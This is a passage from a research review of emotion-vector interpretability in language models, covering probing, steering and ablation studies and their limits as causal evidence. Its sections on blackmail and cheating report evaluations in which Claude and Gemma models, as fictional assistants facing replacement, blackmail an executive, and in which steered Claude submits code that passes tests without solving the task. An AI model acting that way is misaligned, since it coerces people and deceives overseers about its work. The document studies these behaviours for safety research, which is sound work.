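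The researchers then tested whether their vectors depended on such words. For ten concept pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with fillers such as "thing" and "place", ran the altered stories through Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and computed the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the other two had similarities of 0.91 and 0.78. Most of the vectors clearly don't depend on just a handful of distinctive words. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture the underlying concept, but the test doesn't establish this, because masking 60 words leaves the rest of the vocabulary in place, and hundreds of weaker cues could add up to nearly the same direction.

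A vector can separate emotional stories very well without being evidence that the model represents anything more than emotion words, though this doesn't show that language models represent emotions as word lists.

### Emotional texts without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which* (March 2026), Keeman tested whether the signal remains without emotion words by writing 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion through circumstances and behavior alone. In one about grief, a table is laid for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph and an urn stand at the other place. The vignettes cover eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, arises from a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts on the same topics have no emotional content. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from an existing crowdsourced collection.

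Keeman ran these texts through six open models: Google's Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each with and without training to follow instructions. The methods were probes, activation patching, ablation of whole layer components, and comparisons of how the activations cluster.

Probes for whether a text was emotional reached an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model, between 9% and 38% of the way through the layers. Probes for which of the eight emotions a text conveyed did slightly worse without emotion words. Their AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.933 in the smallest instruction-trained model and from 1.000 to 0.989 in the base version of Gemma, with the other models in between. Keeman describes "affect reception", which needs no keywords to detect that something emotionally significant is happening, as a separate process from "emotion categorization", which identifies the emotion and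 partly relies on keywords.

Keeman also tested whether probes transfer between the two kinds of text, and the results are stronger evidence against keyword spotting than the perfect scores. Eight-way probes trained on the texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, which have none. A probe that had learned only the words would have scored about 0.5, so most of what these probes learned from texts with words like "furious" and "devastated" also applied to vignettes about a drained bank account or an untouched plate. Probes trained on the vignettes scored higher on the texts with emotion words, at 0.92 to 0.96, which suggests that the first group relied partly on vocabulary that the vignettes lack.

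The 1 to 7% drop is an uncertain estimate of the effect of removing keywords. The texts with keywords came from members of the public and the vignettes without them from one psychologist, so the two sets differ in style, subject and authorship as well as vocabulary. Any of these differences could make one set easier to classify. In four of the six models, the activations clustered more by set than by emotion.

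Keeman's results may also depend on the task the models were given. The prompt asked for the emotion in the text, and Keeman read the activation at the colon after "Answer", where the model was about to name one. Removing the worked examples from the prompt made almost no difference in the smallest instruction-trained model. But a model that can identify grief when asked to name an emotion may not represent grief when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

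### What the interventions transferred

Keeman's patching experiment moved activations from the texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes. The patch succeeded in up to 7 of 8 pairs when the two texts shared an emotion, and in all 17 pairs when the emotions differed, such as rage inserted into grief. Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal that the content is emotionally significant, not the identity of the emotion. On this account, an activation from a text about rage helps the model recognize grief because the signal causes later layers to process the text as emotional, and those layers then identify the emotion from the text itself.

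*Whether, Not Which* is inconsistent about what counts as success, and the inference depends on that definition. It defines success as a shift in the model's prediction toward the source emotion. By that definition, a rage activation that succeeds in a grief vignette has moved the answer toward rage, which would mean that the patch carried the emotion's identity. But Keeman's interpretation requires that the model correctly named grief after the patch, and the discussion describes the results that way. The samples are also very small. With 8 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 53% to 98%. Comparing these results with patches from neutral texts would show whether the signal has anything to do with emotion.

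The ablations give clearer evidence that emotion words provide a shortcut. In the smallest instruction-trained model, removing the output of the attention heads in one layer lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Twelve of the model's 16 attention layers were critical for the vignettes, meaning that removing any one of them lowered accuracy by more than 20%. Only one layer was critical for the texts with emotion words. Gemma had no critical attention layers for either set. A small model apparently needs most of its layers to infer an emotion from a situation, but far fewer when the text contains an emotion word.

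### One scene in two versions

Keeman's 96 vignettes were too few to answer some of the study's questions. For example, Keeman tested whether grief texts from different situations resembled each other more than they resembled texts about other emotions. None of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction, but the test had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed.

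*AIPsy-Affect*, published a month later, expands the collection to 480 texts. It has 192 emotional vignettes, a matched control for each, 48 vignettes of moderate intensity, and 48 vivid descriptions without emotional content. Each control keeps its vignette's characters, objects, setting and approximate length, and changes only what happens.

In one vignette meant to convey rage, a father has thrown papers across the floor. The statement for his daughter's college fund shows a balance of zero. His brother signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each just too small to trigger a report. In the week of the last withdrawal, the brother urged him to save more for her. The father keeps picking up the phone and putting it down. In the control version, the father has sorted the papers on a table, the fund has grown by 4%, and the six transactions are automatic deposits into an account that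 his brother co-signed. He picks up his phone to check the balance, then returns to his spreadsheet. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long, and neither mentions anger.

Keeman checked the texts with three existing tools. The first, a dictionary of words associated with particular emotions, found slightly fewer such words in the vignettes than in the controls. The second was a small neural network that uses context to classify text by emotion. It rated the vignettes as more emotional than the controls but identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% for a comparison set with emotion words.

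The classifier's 5.2% accuracy is evidence about the texts, but it is little evidence of what large language models can do. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments to choose among seven categories, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. It scored below chance because it answered "disgust" for most kinds of vignettes. Since it does well on text with emotion words, its failure here confirms that Keeman removed the words it needed. The Llama and Gemma probes had an advantage over the classifier because Keeman had trained the probes on vignettes of the same type.

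The third tool, VADER, adds up positive and negative scores for individual words, with a few rules for things like negation. If the vignettes and controls had matching vocabulary, VADER should have found no difference between them, but it found a highly significant one. The published test statistic works out to an AUROC of about 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the neural classifier, so scoring individual words separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones nearly as well as a model that uses context.

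### What a perfect score leaves open

Keeman replies that the words behind the VADER result are not emotion words. Of the 441 strongly positive or negative words VADER found in the texts without emotion vocabulary, none names an emotion. The most frequent include "wrong", "death", "died" and "approved", as well as words such as "hand" and "block" that were counted by accident. VADER's scores also don't match the intended emotions. The median score was slightly positive for rage, grief and loathing, and clearly negative for amazement.

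This is a good answer to the objection that emotion words leaked into the vignettes, but it doesn't address the broader objection that the model responds to words associated with misfortune. Descriptions of theft, failed treatment and death use characteristic words, and a network could learn that these words go together without working out what has happened to anyone. Matching the characters and objects doesn't remove this difference, since a story about theft must still include words that indicate the money is missing.

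VADER's 0.69 is well below the 1.000 that Keeman's probes scored on the earlier vignettes, so sentiment scores for single words cannot account for the whole result. But the probes had the advantage of training on the vignettes, while VADER's word scores were fixed in advance. A fair comparison would use a word-frequency classifier trained on the same vignettes and controls, like the one that scored 0.986 on Scherbakov and colleagues' stories. If that classifier also scored close to 1, the probes' success would be very weak evidence that the activations respond to meaning.

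A perfect score makes this problem worse. Suppose every vignette describes something going badly or unusually well, involves a person with much to gain or lose, and is more dramatic than its control. A detector for any one of these properties would score 1.000, and so would a detector for emotion. The score cannot distinguish between these detectors because the properties always occur together in the test. AUROC also doesn't measure how confident a probe is, since it equals 1 even if every emotional text scores 0.51 and every neutral one 0.49. Researchers can narrow down what a probe detects by testing it on new texts that have one property but lack another.

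Keeman tested whether the probe was detecting drama, or at least vividness, instead of emotion. The original vignettes had more sensory detail than their controls, so a probe might have learned to detect vivid writing. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman wrote 24 more texts that were just as detailed but had no emotional content, on subjects such as a printing press, tidal flats and the calibration of a laboratory instrument. Without retraining, the probe from the smallest instruction-trained model gave these texts an average emotional score of 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. It classified none of the 24 as emotional. The highest score, 0.34, went to a description of a barren salt flat.

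The same control shows that a perfect score can be misleading. At layer 4, probes already separated the emotional vignettes from the plain controls perfectly, but they were worse at telling emotion from vivid description than they were in later layers. Only the vivid neutral texts exposed this weakness. In the earliest layer that Keeman tested, these texts scored 0.32 on average, and some scored above 0.5. Their average fell below 0.17 by layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. This improvement also counts against a pure vocabulary account, since the words of a text stay the same from layer to layer while the probe's mistakes disappear.

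However, the vivid texts were designed to exclude human stakes, relationships, moral issues, urgency and physical danger as well as emotion. A probe that detected people in trouble would also give a low score to a vivid text about a printing press. Keeman's results are therefore as consistent with a representation of what is at stake in a situation as with a representation of emotion.

Keeman wrote all the vignettes, and no independent readers have rated them. Keeman warns that confounds are more likely for some emotions than for others. Texts about disgust may contain dehumanizing phrases, such as calling a child a scheduling problem, that often occur near expressions of disgust in training data. Texts about admiration and amazement may be more interesting than their controls.

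### The Tylenol test

Anthropic instead kept the wording fixed and changed only a number. In its test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 how much Tylenol, a common painkiller, they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose increases to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before Claude's reply rises and the "calm" reading falls.

The prompts contain the same words throughout, so emotion words can't explain the change. Words that describe trouble can't explain it either, which makes this a stricter test than Keeman's matched pairs. This test also measures the emotion vector itself in an ordinary conversation, whereas Keeman trained new probes on models instructed to name an emotion.

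To respond in this way, the model has to combine the number with what it refers to. Eight thousand milligrams of Tylenol is dangerous, but eight thousand steps is a healthy walk. If the "afraid" vector responded to any large number, it would also rise with the number of steps, so varying the steps is a natural control. An even better control is a quantity that is safer when it is larger, such as the number of months a family's savings will last, because a vector that tracks meaning should fall as that number rises.

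A simpler mechanism could still produce the rising curve. Large doses of Tylenol probably appear in training texts near words like "overdose" and "emergency", and the model might have learned that association without estimating the danger. These two explanations overlap, because knowing that a dose is dangerous consists partly of such associations. Unfamiliar cases would distinguish them if the model had to work out the danger, for example by adding up several smaller doses taken over an afternoon or converting a number of tablets into milligrams.

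The fall in "calm" adds less evidence than it seems to, because a single change could account for both readings if the two vectors partly oppose each other, as "afraid" and "joyful" did in the two-number example. The test also cannot distinguish a representation of fear from one of danger, since a higher dose makes the situation more dangerous.

### Where the vectors respond in ordinary text

If the emotion vectors only detected emotion words, they should respond most strongly to those words in ordinary documents. Hollowell checked this in Gemma 2 27B by collecting the 20 documents that most strongly activated each of the 171 vectors. Only 148 of these 3,420 documents contained the vector's own emotion word, and the strongest response fell on that word in 9 of them.

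About half the vectors peaked on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Many of the numbers were part of placeholders such as "NAME_1", which replaced people's names in anonymized chats. The placeholders appeared in sentences about how those people felt or behaved. This makes sense if the vectors respond to whole passages, since attention can gather information about a passage at a token that has little meaning of its own. But random directions peaked on these kinds of tokens even more often, 66% of the time, so part of the pattern has nothing to do with emotion. Some responses looked like errors. The passages that most strongly activated "desperate" and "surprised" included a patent for a combustion engine, and many of the passages had their peak on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't".

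The fear vectors show a subtler form of surface matching. Hollowell looked at the top 20 passages for each of 16 vectors, including "frightened" and "on edge", and found only 72 different peaks among the 320 entries. Hollowell writes that the vectors, at their strongest, behave like "a single racing-heart detector". This is unsurprising because the story instructions ban the word "afraid" and call for physical sensations instead, so stories about fear are likely to be full of pounding hearts and shallow breath. A vector built from these stories can end up matching those stock phrases as easily as it could have matched the banned word.

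van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that the choice of author can matter too. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories without naming the emotions, and then extracted vectors from both models using both sets. In all four combinations, the main axis of variation closely followed human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 at the best layer. The second axis should follow arousal, which distinguishes excited or furious states from calm or gloomy ones. There the correlation never exceeded 0.21 with the stories by Apertus but reached 0.45 and 0.41 with those by Gemma. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily cues, though they have not tested this. The same model can thus appear to represent arousal well or badly depending on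 who wrote the stories.

The arousal results are also the best evidence in Hollowell's study that the layers add information the token embeddings lack. Gemma's token embeddings already captured much of how pleasant the emotions are, but their correlation with human ratings of arousal was only 0.18. At layer 31, the correlation was 0.67.

### Which forms of surface matching remain

The models tested so far respond to more than words that name emotions. Probes trained on emotion words also work on texts that contain none, and changing a number is enough to raise the "afraid" reading in Claude. Keeman's extra texts also make vivid writing an unlikely explanation, but that evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters.

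Keywords still seem to help distinguish one emotion from another, especially in small models. Keeman's probes could still be responding to situational vocabulary, because the vignettes and their controls use different words for what happens. That explanation is less likely for the Tylenol result, where only a number changes and its significance depends on the rest of the sentence. Story-based vectors may respond to conventional signs of emotion, such as a racing heart, as well as to situations that call for emotion. The evidence for a response to meaning is therefore stronger for "afraid" than for most of the other 170 vectors, which need their own tests.

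A direct test would compare sentences that contain the same words in a different order, so that the boy has died in one and the dog has died in the other. If the activations depended only on word counts, the "grief-stricken" reading would be the same for both. If it were reliably higher for the boy's death across many such pairs, the model would have to be combining the words into an account of what happened.

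## Does changing the activation change what the model does?

A vector can respond to the meaning of a text without affecting the reply. Most experiments on this question use steering, which tests whether adding an activation is enough to change the output. Few researchers have used ablation to test whether a model needs the activation.

Some experiments measure which emotion the text expresses, and others measure which actions the model takes. A change of tone is less surprising, because a "joyful" vector comes from stories about joyful people, and adding it may simply make the language of such stories more likely. That doesn't explain as easily why a "desperate" vector would make a model cheat on a programming test.

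### Choosing between activities

Anthropic tested which of 64 activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred. The activities ranged from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" and fell into eight categories, including helpful, neutral and unsafe. Anthropic offered the model every possible pair, 2,016 in all, and asked which activity it would prefer. It then converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 76% of the time. Hong (2026) describes this design in detail in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* and repeats it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

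The activities that Claude preferred also tended to activate pleasant emotion vectors. Across the 64 activities, the rating correlated with the "blissful" reading at 0.71 and with the "hostile" reading at −0.74. These correlations could have a common cause, since an appealing description might raise both the "blissful" reading and the rating. The researchers therefore divided the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector, half as long as the average activation, only while the model was reading activities from one group.

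Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that used to win half its comparisons with another would win about 77% of them after the first change and 15% after the second, if the other's rating stayed the same. A general change in the model's mood or agreeableness wouldn't explain this, because it wouldn't favor the steered activities over the others.

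The researchers repeated the test with 35 emotion vectors. Vectors whose readings followed the model's preferences more closely without steering raised the ratings more when added (correlation 0.85). The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so a single direction for pleasantness could produce most of this pattern. The result is therefore weaker support than 35 separate confirmations would be. The experiment shows that adding these vectors is enough to change the model's choices, although the model never carries out the activities it chooses.

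### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

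*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering raised the blackmail rate to 72% or reduced it to zero. It attributes the 72% to adding "desperate" while suppressing "calm", whereas Jeong attributes it to "desperate" alone. Anthropic reports that "desperate" increased blackmail and "calm" reduced it, so the two accounts differ only on how much of the 50-point rise came from "desperate".

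These results show that the added activations are sufficient to change behavior, but not that desperation caused the original 22% blackmail rate. Adding enough "calm" might prevent blackmail even if desperation had nothing to do with it. A test of necessity would hold the "desperate" activation at the level it has when the model handles routine emails and check whether the blackmail rate falls below 22%.

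Two other vectors had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to expose the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage. Blackmail therefore rose and then fell as the vector got stronger, but the fall did not mean the model behaved any better, since it humiliated the executive instead. The strong vector may have produced something like the behavior of a furious person, who lashes out instead of bargaining, or it may have damaged the model's ability to plan.

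Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Anthropic suggests this removed the model's hesitation. Nervousness is unpleasant, so if pleasantness were all that mattered, subtracting "nervous" should have had an effect similar to adding "calm". A single pleasantness direction therefore does not explain the blackmail results, though it might explain most of the preference results.

### Cheating in a composed tone

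Anthropic ran similar experiments on impossible programming tasks like the one described earlier. Adding the "desperate" activation made Claude more likely to submit code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and adding the "calm" activation made this less likely. As with blackmail, the researchers measured what the model did, and the result shows that changing the activation is sufficient to change the behavior.

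Subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" increased Claude's cheating equally, but the accompanying text differed. When the researchers subtracted "calm", Claude's reasoning became visibly agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "YES! ALL TESTS PASSED!" When they added "desperate", Claude in some cases cheated while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no emotional language.

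This matters because an emotion vector could affect behavior through emotion words. It might make the model write that it is running out of options. Those words then become part of the model's input, and it continues as a person who had written them might. Vectors do influence vocabulary directly. Hong converted each vector in Llama 3.1 8B into scores for every token, as if it were the model's final activation, and found that 57 of the 171 vectors placed their own emotion word among the 20 highest-scoring tokens. If vectors affected behavior only through emotion words, cheating should increase only when the text becomes emotional. The composed cases suggest that the "desperate" vector can affect the choice of solution without first making the model sound desperate.

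The composed cases don't rule out the possibility that the vector increases cheating by changing the written reasoning. Calm reasoning can still contain a statement like "the time limit cannot be met with a standard approach", which could lead to the shortcut. An experimenter could test this by giving the model a fixed piece of reasoning, written without steering, and adding the vector only once the model starts to write code. If cheating still increased, a change in the reasoning could not be the cause. It would also help to know how common the composed cases are, and whether cheating increases as much in them as in the emotional ones. Like any steering result, these cases don't show what normally activates the vector.

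### A reversed effect in Llama

Researchers have since looked for the same effects in open models. Some, including van der Ben and colleagues, recovered similar vectors but left steering to future work. Hong repeated the preference experiment in full.

Hong set eleven criteria for success, nine of which involve no steering, and Llama met all nine. Without steering, its vectors correlated with its preferences about as strongly as Claude's did. The "content" reading correlated with the activity ratings at 0.70, and the "hostile" reading at −0.71.

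The steering results, however, were reversed. Adding a pleasant vector slightly lowered the ratings of the steered activities on average. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between how a vector ordinarily relates to preference and how adding it changes preference was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Only 3 of the 35 changed the ratings in the expected direction. Hong's abstract gives nine of eleven criteria as met, but the results table shows ten, because one of the two steering criteria is based only on the size of the correlation, regardless of sign.

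Hong attributes the reversal to the mix of activities. Under a pleasant vector, helpful and engaging activities gained points as expected, but aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones lost more. Those three categories made up 12 of the 32 steered activities, enough to make the average change negative. In an earlier, smaller run with the same model and four categories of activity, adding "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points, but with eight categories it lowered the average by 4.5. If this explanation is right, the vector's effect depends on the activity, and it strengthens Llama's existing dislikes instead of making everything the model reads more attractive. The mix of activities cannot by itself explain the difference from Claude, since Anthropic also used eight categories and found a large effect in the expected direction.

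The effects in Llama were also tiny. "Content" lowered the average by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised it by 0.7, so an evenly matched activity would still win 49% or 50% of its comparisons. Hong argues that the effects are small because Llama's preferences are weaker, with category averages that span about 690 points compared with roughly 2,500 for Claude's ratings. But Llama's span is 3.6 times smaller, while the effect of the pleasant vector is about 46 times smaller. Differences in procedure may explain some of the remaining gap, because Hong steered at a single layer and Anthropic may have used several.

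Hong selected Llama 3.1 8B after testing several open models on a smaller scale. It was the only one in which pleasant and unpleasant vectors both had the expected effects, so an unlucky choice of model does not explain why the full experiment failed to reproduce the effect that Anthropic found. The full experiment does show that emotion vectors are sufficient to produce small, very regular changes in Llama's choices.

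### Blackmail in two Gemma models

Two projects repeated the blackmail test on Google's Gemma models. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Gemma 3 12B, and *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B. The table compares their blackmail rates with Anthropic's.

| Model | Steered toward calm | No steering | Steered toward desperation |
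|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early snapshot) | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 67% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 86% | 89% |

In the Gemma 3 experiment, the vector came from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing the same situation once in a desperate tone and once in a calm tone. Adding the vector therefore both increases desperation and reduces calm, so the experiment cannot separate the two. The percentages correspond to 2, 10 and 12 runs out of 15. The drop from 10 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 10 to 12 could easily be, so the experiment gives good evidence only for the calming effect.

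The post also reports that all the runs steered toward calm at this strength were coherent, so incoherent output doesn't explain the lower blackmail rate. At twice the strength, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, while steering along four random directions of the same size left none coherent. Doubling the strength of steering toward desperation also reduced blackmail to zero, but only because 93% of the outputs had become incoherent.

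The same experimenter found another direction that distinguished runs that would end in blackmail from runs that would not. A probe could tell them apart at the end of the model's reasoning with an AUROC of about 0.74. Subtracting this direction hardly changed the blackmail rate, which was 53 to 60% compared with 67% without steering. Removing it from all 48 layers brought the rate to zero, but all 15 of those runs were gibberish, so this did not test whether the direction is necessary for blackmail. Oddly, the direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the desperate-calm vector, which did change the behavior. The experimenter could not determine whether the difference came from the emotional part or from the layer and strength used.

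The Gemma 4 results have the expected order but are much weaker. *Gemotions*, the project's public repository, lists 100 trials for each condition, including a fourth in which subtracting "calm" gave a rate of 91%. It describes the 9-point range, from 82% to 91%, as demonstrating causal influence. But if steering had no effect, even these two extremes would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time, and the other differences are smaller. The starting rate of 86% also left little room for an increase.

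The scoring adds further doubt. A reply counted as blackmail if it contained at least two items from a list that included "affair", "reveal" and "consequences", and if it contained more of these items than certain cooperative phrases. By this rule, "I will not reveal the affair" can count as blackmail.

The steering may never have been applied. The code adds the vector only when the model processes more tokens at once than the prompt contains. By default, the software processes the prompt first and then one new token at a time, so the code never adds the vector. If the published rates came from this code with default settings, all four conditions tested the same unsteered model and the differences between them are due to chance. The result is best treated as no evidence either way.

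### Changes of tone in small models

Jeong steered nine small models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The tests included making an aggressive text calm and a neutral one hostile. A separate program that classifies emotions in text detected a shift in the intended direction in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, a small increase in steering strength was enough to reverse the tone, lowering the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raising its probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527.

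GPT-2 and the two Gemma 2 models still wrote coherent text at the highest strength. The Gemma 3 models, which have only a billion parameters, repeated words, as in "contentment contentment". The Llama and Qwen models produced incoherent text, and Qwen mixed in Chinese words, such as a word for "invade" under "hostile". An emotion classifier can count such output as a success, since text that just repeats "contentment" does express a pleasant emotion.

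*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when steering between joy and anger. Three people who did not know which condition each text came from agreed that the tone shifted as intended. Steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger produced mostly garbled profanity.

Both studies show that emotion vectors are enough to change emotional tone. Neither tested whether the model would make a different decision, and neither removed an emotion direction to see whether the model could still express the emotion.

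### Emotion circuits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, investigated which parts of a model produce emotional writing. They gave Llama 3.2 3B short descriptions of everyday events that contained no emotion words, such as a manager praising a report, and told it to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They computed a direction for each emotion from the activations, then looked for the components that contribute most to each direction. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a larger number of simple units called neurons, which process the information at one token.

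To test whether the emotion directions alone were enough to produce emotional replies, the researchers removed the instruction and added the directions at the last token of the user's input. Another language model classified 91.22% of the replies as expressing the intended emotion, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. They then built a "circuit" for each emotion from about 560 selected neurons and heads, ten times the number of attention and neuron stages in the model. Changing the activity of only these components raised the success rate to 99.65%. Surprise improved the most, from 67.71% to 100%. The circuits worked even when the emotion did not suit the event, as with angry replies to good news.

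The researchers made these changes before the model had written anything, so the results show that an activation at the end of the prompt can affect the tone of the reply. Timing alone could not show this. The prompts limited replies to two sentences, so the effect on longer replies may be weaker.

To test whether the most important components were necessary, Wang and colleagues restored the emotion instruction and set those components to zero. Removing two to four neurons per layer sharply lowered the emotion reading, and removing more made less and less difference. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The results for attention heads were similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that the components are necessary and sufficient for emotional expression.

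The ablations do not establish the first part of this conclusion, because the researchers scored the model's internal emotion readings and not its text. They also chose the neurons for how much they added to the reading, so arithmetic guarantees that removing them lowers the reading in the same layer, just as it guaranteed the rise in the "afraid" reading in the two-number model. Effects on later layers are not guaranteed in this way, so they are real findings, but they still concern only the reading. A model told to reply in anger might sound just as angry without these neurons, and the experiment would not have detected this.

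The results were less clear in a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the two most important neurons per layer again lowered the emotion reading by 71 to 200 points, compared with 0.27 for random neurons. But removing one random attention head per layer lowered it by 129 points, more than removing the supposedly most important head did for five of the six emotions. The chosen heads had clearly larger effects than random ones only when the researchers removed several at once.

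Steering the tone of Qwen's replies succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Using the circuits at double strength gave an average success rate of 66%, but only 18% for anger.

The circuits' success in Qwen also depended heavily on whether the event was positive or negative. The sadness circuit produced a sad reply to 96% of negative events and 32% of positive ones. The happiness circuit produced a happy reply to every positive event but only 60% of negative ones.

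### What models lose without the emotion directions

Khan and colleagues came closer to testing whether emotion directions are necessary for a model's output. They removed eight of these directions from two small Qwen models that were judging whether texts were positive or negative. The small extra losses of accuracy reported earlier came from removing the directions only partially. Emotion directions account for more of an activation than random ones do, so they scaled down the removal until both kinds changed the activations equally. Judging by the average changes, they removed about 40% of the emotional component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger.

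Removing all of it had a much larger effect. Accuracy on tweets fell by more than nine points in each model, from about 87% to 78%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point. But complete removal also disturbed the activations about 6 times as much as random removal in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger, so some of the loss could come from general damage. The models depend on these directions to some extent, though 78% is still far better than guessing. On film reviews, complete removal lowered accuracy by only 1.5 and 4.17 points in the two models.

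The researchers also tested sufficiency by steering along a direction that separates the four pleasant emotions from the four unpleasant ones. After they removed patterns common in neutral text from this direction, steering along it changed the models' judgments more than steering along any of 50 random directions of the same size. Without that step, at least one random direction had a larger effect. Together, the experiments provide evidence of sufficiency and some evidence of necessity, but only for labeling the emotional content of other people's writing. They did not test effects on the tone of the models' own writing or on choices such as whether to cheat.

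For choices of that kind, the researchers have shown that adding an activation can change the model's behavior, but not that the behavior normally depends on it. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), for example, adding a "pain" vector made models press a button that caused harm instead of a harmless one. The same direction also became active without steering when users insulted or dismissed the model. Yet in 560 first choices after such conversations, the model never pressed the button that did nothing but harm. The conversations may activate the direction too weakly, or steering may change something that the conversations do not.

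## When is a steering result weak evidence of a cause?

Steering with a vector can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally rely on that vector. A tap below the knee makes the leg kick, but people kick footballs without one. Some papers overlook this distinction. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), for example, defines an emotion vector as functional if adding it changes behavior.

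A vector can explain a model's ordinary behavior only if its reading changes without steering, and by enough to affect the output. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail whenever its "desperate" reading passes 5, but the emails in the test never raise that reading above 2. Adding 10 to the reading would produce blackmail every time, even though the vector played no part in any blackmail the model committed without steering.

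### One direction, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reports two experiments in which vectors steer well but have no single meaning. In the first, one vector steers a language model toward four different tasks, only one at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing responses with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steer toward their own task, but their sum steers toward a third task unrelated to either.

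According to the linear representation hypothesis, high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic describes two parts of the hypothesis, neither of which holds for Hewitt's vectors. The first is that a larger amount of a direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it applies. The second is that adding two directions combines their concepts.

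A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Write [x]₊ for a unit that outputs zero when x is negative and x otherwise, and suppose a later layer computes

[r − 1]₊ − 2[r − 2]₊ + [r − 3]₊

from the reading r along some direction. The result is zero until r reaches 1, climbs to 1 at r = 2, and is back to zero from r = 3 onward. A network with several such bumps in different places would do different things at different strengths. Sums can behave just as oddly. If a and b are the readings along two directions, [a − b]₊ responds when a is 1 and b is 0, but not when both are 1, while [a + b − 1]₊ does the opposite.

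Emotion vectors may not behave like this, but an experiment at one strength can't rule it out. Khan and colleagues tried three strengths and measured how far steering toward pleasant emotions shifted their larger model's preference for the answer "positive" over "negative". On tweets, vectors 1%, 2.5% and 5% as long as the activation produced shifts of 0.240, 0.603 and 1.214, which is almost exactly proportional. But any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range, and Anthropic's preference experiment used vectors half as long as the average activation, ten times the largest strength tested here.

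Combined steering needs the same caution, since adding "desperate" while suppressing "calm" may do something that neither change would do alone.

### Are optimized vectors a fair test?

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until the desired responses become likely. Researchers instead made the emotion vectors by averaging activations over stories, and looked at their effects only afterward. One can object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because an activation space with thousands of dimensions contains many strange directions, and a search for strange effects will find some of them.

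Hewitt anticipates the objection that vectors trained by gradient descent are less natural than averages of activations, and disagrees. He replies that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that it isn't clear why it would be more natural. Trained vectors also steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who considers the distinction critical should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

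The reply refutes the assumption that averaging guarantees a meaningful vector. Its appeal to better steering is less convincing, because a vector can control a model well without being something the model uses. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments show that good steering doesn't establish what a direction means, but they don't show that the "desperate" vector changes meaning as its strength increases.

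### Interpretability illusions

Researchers had already found a related problem in activation patching. To isolate one concept, they often use subspace patching, which replaces only the activation's component along one or a few directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

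Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model's output equals the second. A threatening prompt gives (1,0) and an ordinary prompt gives (−1,0), so the prompts differ only in the first number, which no later layer uses. Patching along the direction (1,1) replaces the ordinary prompt's component in that direction with the threatening prompt's. This changes (−1,0) to (0,1) and raises the output from 0 to 1. But the threatening prompt itself produces an output of 0, so the increase is weak evidence that this direction is where the model represents threat.

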